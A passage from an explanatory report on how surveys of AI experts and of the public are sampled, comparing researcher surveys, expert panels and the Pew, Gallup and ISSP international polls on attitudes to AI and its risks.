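| Philosophy of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
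| 100 most-cited living authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The median dates differ by only ten years, less than the 17-year difference that a change of question format produced in ESPAI, but the probability of an extremely bad outcome differs fourfold. The participants of the general intelligence conferences stand out on every measure. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to reaching the goal, 46% of them picked whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), compared with none of the most-cited authors.

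The general intelligence group had the most unusual views and the highest response rate. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so these people knew who was writing to them. Most of the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors probably did not. As a result, the general intelligence group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of respondents. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome from 18% to about 12%.

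Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI research who had given a keynote speech at the 2011 conference, refused to take part in that survey, writing that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The dates they predicted were earlier than the average for their groups, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that sceptics were missing. But the other 25 still did not respond, and someone as scornful as Dreyfus would be especially unlikely to answer a reminder.

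### Why nominees resemble the people who name them

Müller and Bostrom chose the groups they surveyed, whereas in *snowball sampling* the participants do some of the recruiting. Each names a few more experts or forwards the link, and the newcomers may do the same. This suits a population that nobody has listed, because people in a small field know one another. But they mostly know colleagues who studied at the same places, go to the same meetings and worry about the same things, a tendency sociologists call homophily.

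The invented institute from the start of the report can show how much this matters. Of the 6,000 authors on its list, 25% support a legal limit on the size of new AI systems. Suppose that every author has ten close colleagues. A supporter's ten include seven other supporters, while a non-supporter's ten include only one. (These numbers are consistent: 1,500 supporters with three non-supporting colleagues each make 4,500 links, and so do 4,500 non-supporters with one supporting colleague each.)

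The institute starts with people it met at a workshop on regulation, 60% of whom support the limit, and asks them to name colleagues. If everyone names equally many at random, the share of supporters among the nominees is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

or 46%. The institute can then ask the nominees for names, and so on.

| Round | Supporters, if everyone names equally many people | Supporters, if supporters name twice as many as others |
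|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 60% | 60% |
| First nominees | 46% | 55% |
| Second nominees | 38% | 53% |
| Third nominees | 33% | 51% |
| After very many rounds | 25% | 50% |

If everyone names the same number of people, each round removes 40% of the remaining error, and a long enough chain would reach the true share of 25%. If a team stops after one round, the share is 46% among the people named in that round and higher in the whole panel, which includes the starting group. If supporters of a limit care more about the survey and name twice as many colleagues, the chain settles at 50%, and more rounds do not correct this.

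Nomination also makes the usual statistics hard to interpret. A researcher's chance of joining the panel depends on how many acquaintances are already in it, and nobody records that. For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) wrote to 454 specialists in AI-generated falsehoods and invited them to forward the questionnaire. They received 54 valid answers and report a response rate of 11.9% (54/454). But nobody knows how many copies were forwarded or how many of the 54 answers came that way, so the response rate among the original 454 could be lower.

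The three researchers work in Germany and France, and 43% of their respondents were in the European Union. Another 48% were in North America or the rest of Europe. In this sample, 78% picked election interference through fake video as one of the most urgent risks. No respondents were in Africa or Latin America, where fact-checkers might put a different risk first.

### A Delphi panel of risk specialists

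Saeri and colleagues used networks on a much larger scale and with more structure. Their study followed the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer several times. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers and other participants' anonymous reasons, and can revise their own answers. The aim is to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025.

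The 272 participants, from 37 countries, came through the public form, the professional networks, nominations from other participants, and emails to experts in the team's own database of conference attendees, authors and people whom colleagues had recommended. Only the emails and nominations have a response rate, which was 20% (163 of 826).

The team also reports that 214 participants, or 79%, completed all three rounds. That is a good rate for a long questionnaire, but it covers only people who had already agreed to take part. If the 163 invitees who joined finished at the same rate as the other participants, about 16% of the 826 people invited completed all three rounds.

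The panel covered 37 countries, but of the 211 participants in the published regional count, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, compared with 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Only nine participants worked for a frontier AI company. Many participants also co-authored the paper, and its author list includes five people from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, four from one cybersecurity centre at Berkeley and four from AI Standards Lab. Nomination produces clusters like these, but the team's own emails could have produced them too.

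Participants rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5 and estimated the probability that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and the collapse of democracy worldwide.

| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to cause mass harm, for instance by deception or weapons design) | 3.49 | 21.5% |
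| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five severity scores lie within 0.05 points of one another, so their order means little. The probabilities are more informative. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%, and five still did in a second scenario with cost-effective safeguards in place: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

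The rating method probably pushed these figures up, because each person rated only the risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their specialty. The number of people eligible to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The results were less clear-cut when all participants could choose their top three concerns from the full list. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%, and excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it had ranked twentieth by severity.

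The published averages pool the four channels, so they can't show whether volunteers gave higher numbers than invited experts. Suppose the untracked 40% of the panel who came through the form and the networks put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 30% on average. The others would then have averaged about 16%, still well above the 10% line. But if the same 40% averaged 20% for false information, the others would have averaged 8%, and that risk would drop off the list of eighteen. The finding that specialists see several AI risks as serious therefore depends less on who was recruited than the count of risks above 10% does.

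### Choosing forecasters for a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, used a slower and more expensive method to recruit experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the team wanted the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and built lists for four fields. The computer science list held highly cited authors and writers of top-rated conference papers, and the economics list held mainly experts on AI and technology. The industry list held people who had worked on leading models or at well-funded AI companies, and the policy list held research staff at prominent institutes. Too few people joined, so the team extended all four lists.

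| Field | Starting list | Extended list | Joined | Joined, as a share of the extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

The team also let invited people recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. A recommended person had to meet the criteria for one of the lists or have enough academic citations, and this rule excluded only seven people who signed up. The table accounts for 280 of the panel's 339 experts. If the other 59 all came by recommendation, about a third of the recommended people joined, compared with 7% of people on the lists. That gap would fit the theory, because people are less likely to ignore an invitation that comes through a colleague.

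Murphy and colleagues took the unusual step of weighting LEAP's panel for ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of its members work on AI risk. In an earlier forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, about 42% of the 80 experts had been to an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the *superforecasters*, people with a record of highly accurate predictions. For LEAP, the team looked up who on its starting list had ties to the movement, using a deliberately broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety, and found that 14.3% did. It then weighted the answers so that these people count for the same share of the panel as of the list, and also adjusted for age, gender, experience and other traits.

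Ties to a movement that worries about extinction are much more closely related to a person's view of AI than age or gender is. The weighting hardly changed the results, which suggests that the network did not distort the panel much relative to the list. The weighting can't show whether the list resembles AI experts in general, since the team compiled the list itself.

Most of LEAP's superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament on world events sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The company that keeps the list of superforecasters helped the institute invite 67, and about 60 joined. Selection by past accuracy has an advantage over nomination, because these people qualified on questions that mostly had nothing to do with AI. They are still volunteers who enjoy forecasting, not a cross-section of any profession.

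The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's latest forecasts of AI risks, made in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, depending on how quickly AI improves up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

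| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such a disaster happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that year for the experts.

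The Delphi panel's figures are much higher. Its participants put a 21.5% chance on a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The financial threshold was $100 billion in both studies. Part of the gap arises because the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The Delphi scale also covered less tangible harms, such as a global loss of privacy. The panels were also recruited differently. Delphi panellists had to have worked on AI's risks or governance, while LEAP's rules favoured prominence, and a quarter of its weight goes to economists.

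Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in LEAP gave similar forecasts on AI progress, with few statistically significant differences. This is evidence against the popular idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than company employees. The similarity may also reflect who joins, because people who find the subject overblown have little reason to spend time on it every month.

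### People who chose to be in the room

Some surveys draw their sample from the people attending an event. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. No one answered below 5%, the median answer in ESPAI.

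The question covered every cause, not only AI, but that hardly explains a fivefold difference. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, and even less likely to be invited to the summit. The 25% therefore reflects the views of people who work on preventing the risk, and doesn't measure how many AI researchers share their concern. It also leaves out attendees who declined to publish their answers, though this probably matters less.

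The setting may also have affected the same group's views on spending. In the survey, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic pointed out that several widely read memos for the meeting had argued for this, and that some attendees had read them before answering. The organisers replied that many attendees had thought about the question long before. Both may be right, and the survey can't separate opinions people brought with them from those they picked up at the event.

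*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey that measured opinion twice. In March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The book's title probably influenced who came. Before the talk 129 people answered the survey, and 113 answered afterwards. The paper, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, compares the 89 who answered both times.

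The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, with 29 people raising their estimate, six lowering it and 54 keeping it. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Self-selection can't explain a change within the same person, so this is decent evidence that the evening persuaded some people. Politeness towards the speaker could explain part of the shift, as could the absence of the 40 people who answered only beforehand, some of whom may have left unconvinced.

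Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. The surveys were two years apart, and the groups differed in age, with only four undergraduates among the 89. Still, reporting the 93% as the opinion of "Harvard" would be very misleading, even though the survey was honest.

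### Better answers from fewer kinds of people

The main advantage of panels over a mass email is that respondents spend more time on the survey. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and its superforecasters 90, compared with about 16 minutes for ESPAI. LEAP's panelists also write down their reasons, which can show where a disagreement lies when percentages alone would not. In the 2026 risk survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether a disaster could grow to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

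Asking the same people a question more than once is also useful. Each ESPAI round surveys a new set of authors, so a change between rounds may come partly from a change in who answered. LEAP repeated a 2025 question in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. In a standing panel, most of such a shift has to come from people changing their minds, although members who drop out can still distort it.

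Dated forecasts can also be checked against what happened, and a group that doesn't represent any wider population can still forecast well. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was a score of 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 points too low. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

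The respondents' accuracy in predicting benchmark scores does not show how common their views are in the field. Three-quarters of the 421 respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. In ESPAI, 38% of authors gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. A newsletter about AI's growing abilities attracts people who already expect a lot from them, and its subscriber list has no known relation to the profession.

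## Public surveys that choose respondents at random

Invited panels depend on whom a survey team already knows. Surveys of the public can avoid this because people can be reached at home or by phone, so a team can draw addresses or phone numbers at random and contact whoever it finds there. The American pollsters Pew and Gallup both do this in their international surveys about AI. In September 2026 they published reports that seemed to contradict each other.

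### How to find a stranger by chance

Face-to-face surveys usually use a map to choose areas first, then households within them. Suppose a country has 5 million households and the team can afford 1,000 interviews. It draws 100 districts at random, giving each a chance proportional to its number of households, and then picks ten households at random in each. A district with 20,000 households has a 40% chance of being drawn, and each household in it then has a 0.05% chance. For a district with 2,000 households, the two chances are 4% and 0.5%. Multiplying the two chances gives 1 in 5,000 in both districts, so a household's overall chance doesn't depend on where it is.

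Where nobody keeps a list of addresses, the interviewer starts at a random point and follows a fixed route, knocking on, say, every tenth door. In each home the interviewer picks one adult at random, for example by Pew's birthday rule, because the person who opens the door is more likely to be retired or at home with children. Picking one adult per home gives people in larger households a lower chance of an interview. If each home has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being chosen, an adult who lives alone has that same chance, but someone who lives with three other adults has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The team corrects for this by giving the second person's answers four times the weight.

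Ten interviews in one district are worth less than ten spread across the country, because neighbours tend to have similar incomes and often similar opinions. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups instead of within them. With m interviews per district and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

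1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If 5% of the variation in answers lies between districts, interviewing ten people in each district multiplies the sampling variance by 1.45 and raises the margin of error for 1,000 interviews from 3.1 points to 3.7.

Random dialling uses computer-generated phone numbers instead of a map, so people with unlisted numbers can also be chosen. It costs much less than sending interviewers. But many of the numbers belong to businesses or to nobody, and people with two phones are twice as likely to get a call. Pollsters use it mainly in richer countries, where nearly all adults have a phone.

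Panels recruited by post, like Pew's, choose people at random only once, at recruitment. An online panel can miss people without internet access. According to Pew Research Center (2026), Pew ran its US panel entirely online between 2016 and June 2024 and gave tablets and data plans to members who had no internet at home. It now also adapts its questions for phone interviews.

### What an 87% response rate leaves out

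In February 2026, Pew asked 5,854 members of this panel to take a survey about AI, and 5,119 (87%) did. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a *cumulative response rate* of 3%, the same as for its 2024 survey, because that figure also counts people lost before the survey began.

Pew's cumulative response rate was 3%, and 87% of the panel members it surveyed took part. So of every 1,000 people Pew originally tried to recruit, roughly 34 were on the panel and 30 of those answered. If every member had taken part, the cumulative rate would have been about 3.4%, which still rounds to 3%. The 87% rate is evidence that members reliably answer, but it is almost no help in judging whether they resemble the country's population.

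Two surveys suggest how the missing 97% might differ in their opinions about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup found a similar pattern in 2026: people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). A survey that loses people who are rarely online will therefore tend to understate concern.

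According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), which summarises Pew's newest global survey, wealthier and better-educated people in many middle-income countries were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Much of the gap arose because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. A survey that reached too few of them in such a country would make the public look more pessimistic about jobs, and possibly more positive about AI in general.

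This is a good reason to pay for doorstep interviews in countries where many people are offline. It also means that nobody can say in general whether surveys that miss people overstate or understate public worry about AI.

### Two reports, five days apart

On 17 September 2026, Pew published Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), which presents a survey of 37 countries. On 22 September, Gallup published Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), which also covers 37 countries. By coincidence, each report's main finding held in 34 of its 37 countries.

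| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey | 2026 World Poll, run with Microsoft |
| Countries | 37, including the United States, Australia, South Korea, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand | 37 of a planned 140 or so, including the United States, Egypt and Palestine |
| Interviews | Phone, face to face and online | Usually phone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones |
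| Question behind the headline | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years | Whether people have positive or negative feelings about AI |
| People counted | Adults, including those who were not sure | Adults for feelings, and adults aware of AI for its expected effects |
| Main finding | More people expected fewer jobs than more jobs in 34 countries | More people had positive than negative feelings in 34 countries |

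Interview quality is unlikely to explain the contrast. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the Spring 2026 survey lists Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre as the three organisations that directed the interviews.

Pew summarises its results with *country medians*. For each answer, it ranks the 37 national percentages and takes the middle one, so every country counts equally. TechSpot reports medians of 46% for fewer jobs, 9% for more jobs, 13% for little difference and 25% for "not sure". These add up to 93% because the middle country differs from answer to answer, and they may not match the results of any one country.

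The share of people expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected a gain in jobs than a loss, by 27% to 26%. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people chose "not sure".

Gallup's figures are more positive. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 25 countries most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and that in 18 most expected it to be good for their country. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

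### Where the contrast comes from

The headlines are about different things, since someone can expect AI to cut jobs and still enjoy using it. If that fully explained the difference between them, a Pew question about feelings should have produced results like Gallup's.

Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and the results were much more negative than Gallup's. Across the 37 countries, a median of 37% were more concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited. TechSpot names Israel as the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. An article by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026) ("People around the world said what they expect from AI"), also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Even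 by АПН's count, concern was ahead in 32 of Pew's 37 countries, whereas positive feelings were ahead in 34 of Gallup's.

Canada seems to be in both surveys, which makes it a useful test. In Pew's, according to АПН, 50% of Canadians were more concerned than excited, so excitement must have been well behind. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote its report, told Gault that Canada ranked near the top for worry, but Canada isn't one of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed. The two surveys therefore seem to give opposite results for the same country in the same year. The choice of countries can't explain that, and neither can the people who had never heard of AI, since Canada probably has few of them.

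That leaves the question itself as the most likely cause. In Pew's 2025 survey, the medians were 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. We can't tell which way the middle group would lean if they had to choose. In a country with exactly those figures, more than 71% of them would have to choose the positive side for positive feelings to come out ahead.

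The wording may matter as much as the answer options. "Concerned" can describe a judgement as well as an emotion, and a person may be concerned about AI as they are about road safety, without feeling bad when they get into a car. "Excited" is a stronger word, and someone who finds AI handy may not be excited about it. Pew also asked about the *increased use* of AI, which not everyone has chosen, whereas Gallup asked about emotions towards AI itself, which may make a daily chatbot user think first of the chatbot.

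The choice of countries affects how often each result occurs. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen data from Germany or France when he spoke to Gault. Pew surveyed both countries, and in France 60% of people expected fewer jobs. Besides Canada, Diego-Rosell named the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta as countries near the top for worry. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these countries also use AI. Further results from western Europe could add more mostly negative countries, but most of the roughly 100 countries still to come are outside the West, so the global results might not become any more negative.

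Gallup's results on the expected effects of AI include only adults who are aware of AI. Median awareness was 81%, so nearly one adult in five is missing from those results in the median country. This filter can raise a percentage a good deal without changing anyone's opinion. In Pew's survey, people who knew little about AI could answer "not sure". Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe why uneven awareness makes questions about AI's effects hard to write.

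The form of the summary matters least, though it makes both headlines sound more uniform than the data are. Counting countries treats a one-point lead the same as a 50-point lead. If two more people in every hundred in Nigeria had expected job losses, Nigeria would have been counted the same way as Australia. Each country also counts equally, so Malta has as much weight as the United States.

None of this suggests that either organisation made a mistake, although Gallup's partner, Microsoft, sells AI. A reader could accept both headlines, because in most countries surveyed, more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and many of those same people like having it. But the answers don't support claims as strong as "the world is optimistic about AI" or "the world is concerned about AI", since so many people lean towards optimism or concern depending on the question.

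### Is concern growing?

Pew's 2025 survey looks like a natural baseline for the 2026 one. Outside the United States, Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Comparing the two years gives these medians:

| | 2025 (25 countries) | 2026 (37 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 34% | 37% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 42% | 41% |

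A rise of three points in the median doesn't necessarily mean that anybody became more concerned, because Pew increased the number of countries from 25 to 37. Suppose that opinion in the original 25 stayed exactly the same. Ranked from least to most concerned, the 13th of them was the median. If all 12 new countries were more concerned than the original 25, the median would move to the country that used to rank 19th. If all 12 were less concerned, it would move to the one that used to rank seventh. Neither extreme is realistic, but a few additions on one side could easily shift the median by three points.

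It is safer to track changes in each country separately. Lippert's subtitle refers to growing concern "in some places" rather than worldwide. АПН attributes the increase to younger people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

In the United States, Pew has repeatedly asked people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 50% to 52%, and the share who were more excited fell from 10% to 9%. The 2026 figures have a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys is wider, at about 2.5 points, so these changes may be due to chance. Expectations about jobs have changed more clearly. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by seven points in two years, to 71%. Pew had not asked the jobs question in any other country before,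 so its surveys can't show whether expectations have changed elsewhere.

For its 2025 survey, Pew questioned Americans in two separate waves of its panel. In March it asked about trust in governments to regulate AI, and in June about concern and excitement over AI. It couldn't compare the two samples directly, so it left the United States out of some of its analysis.

### How much opinion differs between countries

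Reports on global opinion usually rank countries, which makes nationality look like the main thing that divides people. A different dataset suggests that it explains little. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a collaboration of research institutes that put the same set of questions to people in many countries. Its 2024 module on digital life covers 29 countries so far. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults to three of its questions:

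- how worried they are that within ten years machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many human jobs, on a five-point scale
- how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 10
- how comfortable they would be having an operation performed by a robot, on the same scale.

On average across the 29 countries, about 60% of respondents were "very" or "somewhat" worried about jobs. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the United States at 68%. On average, about 57% were uncomfortable with driverless cars (an answer of 0 to 3), and about half were uncomfortable with robot surgery.

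Bautista and colleagues then calculated the intraclass correlation, the same measure that describes how alike neighbours are, this time for countries instead of districts. Only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

A gap of 39 points between Finland and the Philippines is consistent with 5% to 7% of the variance lying between countries. When 60% of people give one answer and 40% the other, the variance of the answers is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If 5% of that lies between countries, the variance between countries is 0.012. Its square root is 0.11, so a typical country lies about 11 points from the average. With 7%, it would be 13 points. Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which works on a slightly different scale, but the result is similar. Among 29 countries, that spread should produce a range about as wide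 as the observed one, which runs from 43% to 82%.

Even in a sample drawn half from Finland and half from the Philippines, the two most extreme countries, differences between the countries would account for only about 16% of the variation in worry about jobs. The rest would be within each country, because 43% of Finns are worried and 18% of Filipinos are not.

By this calculation, most of the disagreement is within countries, so a global average depends heavily on which people a survey reaches in each one. A sample that is too young or too urban can be off by more than the gap between two countries in a ranking. Bautista and colleagues warn against treating small differences in the middle of their charts as a precise order.

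The choice of countries affects an average much more than the number of interviews does. With 42,000 interviews, the margin of sampling error is about half a point. But if the 29 countries were a random draw from a larger set, and each typically lay 11 points from the average, the average of 29 would have a margin of about 4 points. Interviewing twice as many people in the same countries would barely reduce it. In practice, the ISSP doesn't draw countries at random but covers those where a member institute took part, and 17 of the 29 are in the European Union. The average describes these 29 countries, and Bautista and colleagues state that it doesn't estimate world opinion.

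Some of the measured differences between countries may come from how and when people were interviewed rather than from nationality. The institutes chose their own interview methods and fieldwork dates, which ran from late 2022 to early 2026. ChatGPT, which made AI a household topic, appeared in November 2022. Respondents in one country may have answered before most people there had used such a tool, and those in another after three years of news about it. The American interviews took place in 2024. Different dates could exaggerate or hide differences between countries, and the single figure of 5% to 7% can't separate the effect of dates from national attitudes.

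The ISSP also shows how much a country's place in a ranking depends on the question. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, and 82% of Filipinos were worried about AI taking jobs. Yet in Pew's 2026 survey, more Filipinos were unsure than expected job losses. People can worry about job losses without firmly expecting them, and the categories used in the ISSP analysis included a neutral midpoint but no "not sure" option. South Koreans were consistently among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery, but they tied with Australians as the most likely to expect fewer jobs. The high level of worry in the Philippines also conflicts with Diego-Rosell's remark to Gault that worry about AI was apparently "a uniquely Western phenomenon".

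### Five American surveys that agree

The United States has enough random-sample surveys to check them against one another. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five from 2026 and excluded polls that anyone can join online. For one of the five, Quinnipiac University called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. The other four surveys used online panels whose members had been recruited at random, mostly by post.

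| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% positive, more negative |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

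The share of Americans with a positive view is 9% or 34%, depending on the survey question. Much of that difference probably comes from the middle option, which 37% chose in Pew's survey. Despite the differences in wording, negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. Gallup's World Poll, which asked a different question, also put the United States among its three mostly negative countries.

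The formula for unequal answering gives the gap in response rates that could have produced each result if equal numbers of the public were mainly concerned and mainly excited. For Pew's figures, concerned people would have to have been 5.8 times as likely to answer as excited ones (52 divided by 9), far more than any gap that the surveys of AI researchers found. For Quinnipiac's, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough, which is large but not absurd. Quinnipiac's result alone would therefore be fairly weak evidence.

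Its agreement with the other four surveys makes it much stronger, because a phone poll and a panel recruited by post miss people for different reasons. But all five rely on willing respondents, and if those people are more suspicious of technology than the rest, all five overstate concern. The known link between low internet use and concern suggests the opposite, that surveys miss more worried people than enthusiasts.

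The wrong mix of political parties in a sample would hardly change its estimate of public concern about AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, so a sample with ten points too many Democrats and ten points too few Republicans would overstate national concern by only 0.7 points.

Roser also reports that when Pew first asked its question in 2021, about twice as many Americans were mainly concerned as mainly excited, and that the ratio is now more than five to one. However, the 2021 question opened with a short definition of AI that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. These harmless examples may have made people a little less worried, so some of the increase could come from dropping them. Pew treats the answers as one trend, and the change in wording seems unlikely to account for the whole increase.

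The most striking figure in Roser's comparison comes from a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of Americans said "very" and 35% said "somewhat". Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. Most of them probably do, but the poll didn't measure how likely they think it is. A person can be somewhat concerned about a danger they put at one in a thousand. The question also named the danger itself, rather than letting respondents raise it.

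## Public surveys that use online volunteers and quotas

Choosing people at random in dozens of countries is slow and expensive, so many of the most quoted figures on what the world thinks of AI come from people who volunteer for online surveys. The polling company then balances each national sample by age and sex. The best known of these surveys is the yearly AI Monitor from the polling company Ipsos.

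### How people end up in an online survey

An *opt-in panel* is a pool of volunteers who have signed up to take surveys. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes how companies build one. They advertise on websites and by email, mainly offering money. People who respond fill in a profile, which the company uses to pick members for each survey. Gallup adds that companies also recruit from lists, such as the members of airline loyalty schemes, and that most panels let people sign up without an invitation.

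The name "volunteer panel" can mislead, because members of Pew's random panel also agreed to join. Pew picks addresses at random and writes to them, whereas a volunteer panel accepts whoever signs up, so nobody knows what chance any given person had of joining. Companies can't easily use Pew's method online, because no complete list of email addresses exists, and American law and industry rules discourage mass emailing.

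*River sampling* recruits people as they browse the web instead of drawing on a panel. After someone clicks on an invitation and answers a few screening questions, software called a router sends them to a survey that needs people like them. Ipsos' *Ampario Overview* (2015) describes the company's own version, which finds people through social networks, gaming sites and reward sites and pays them in a currency they value. Ipsos uses it in countries where it has no panel, and for people who are hard to recruit or keep as panel members.

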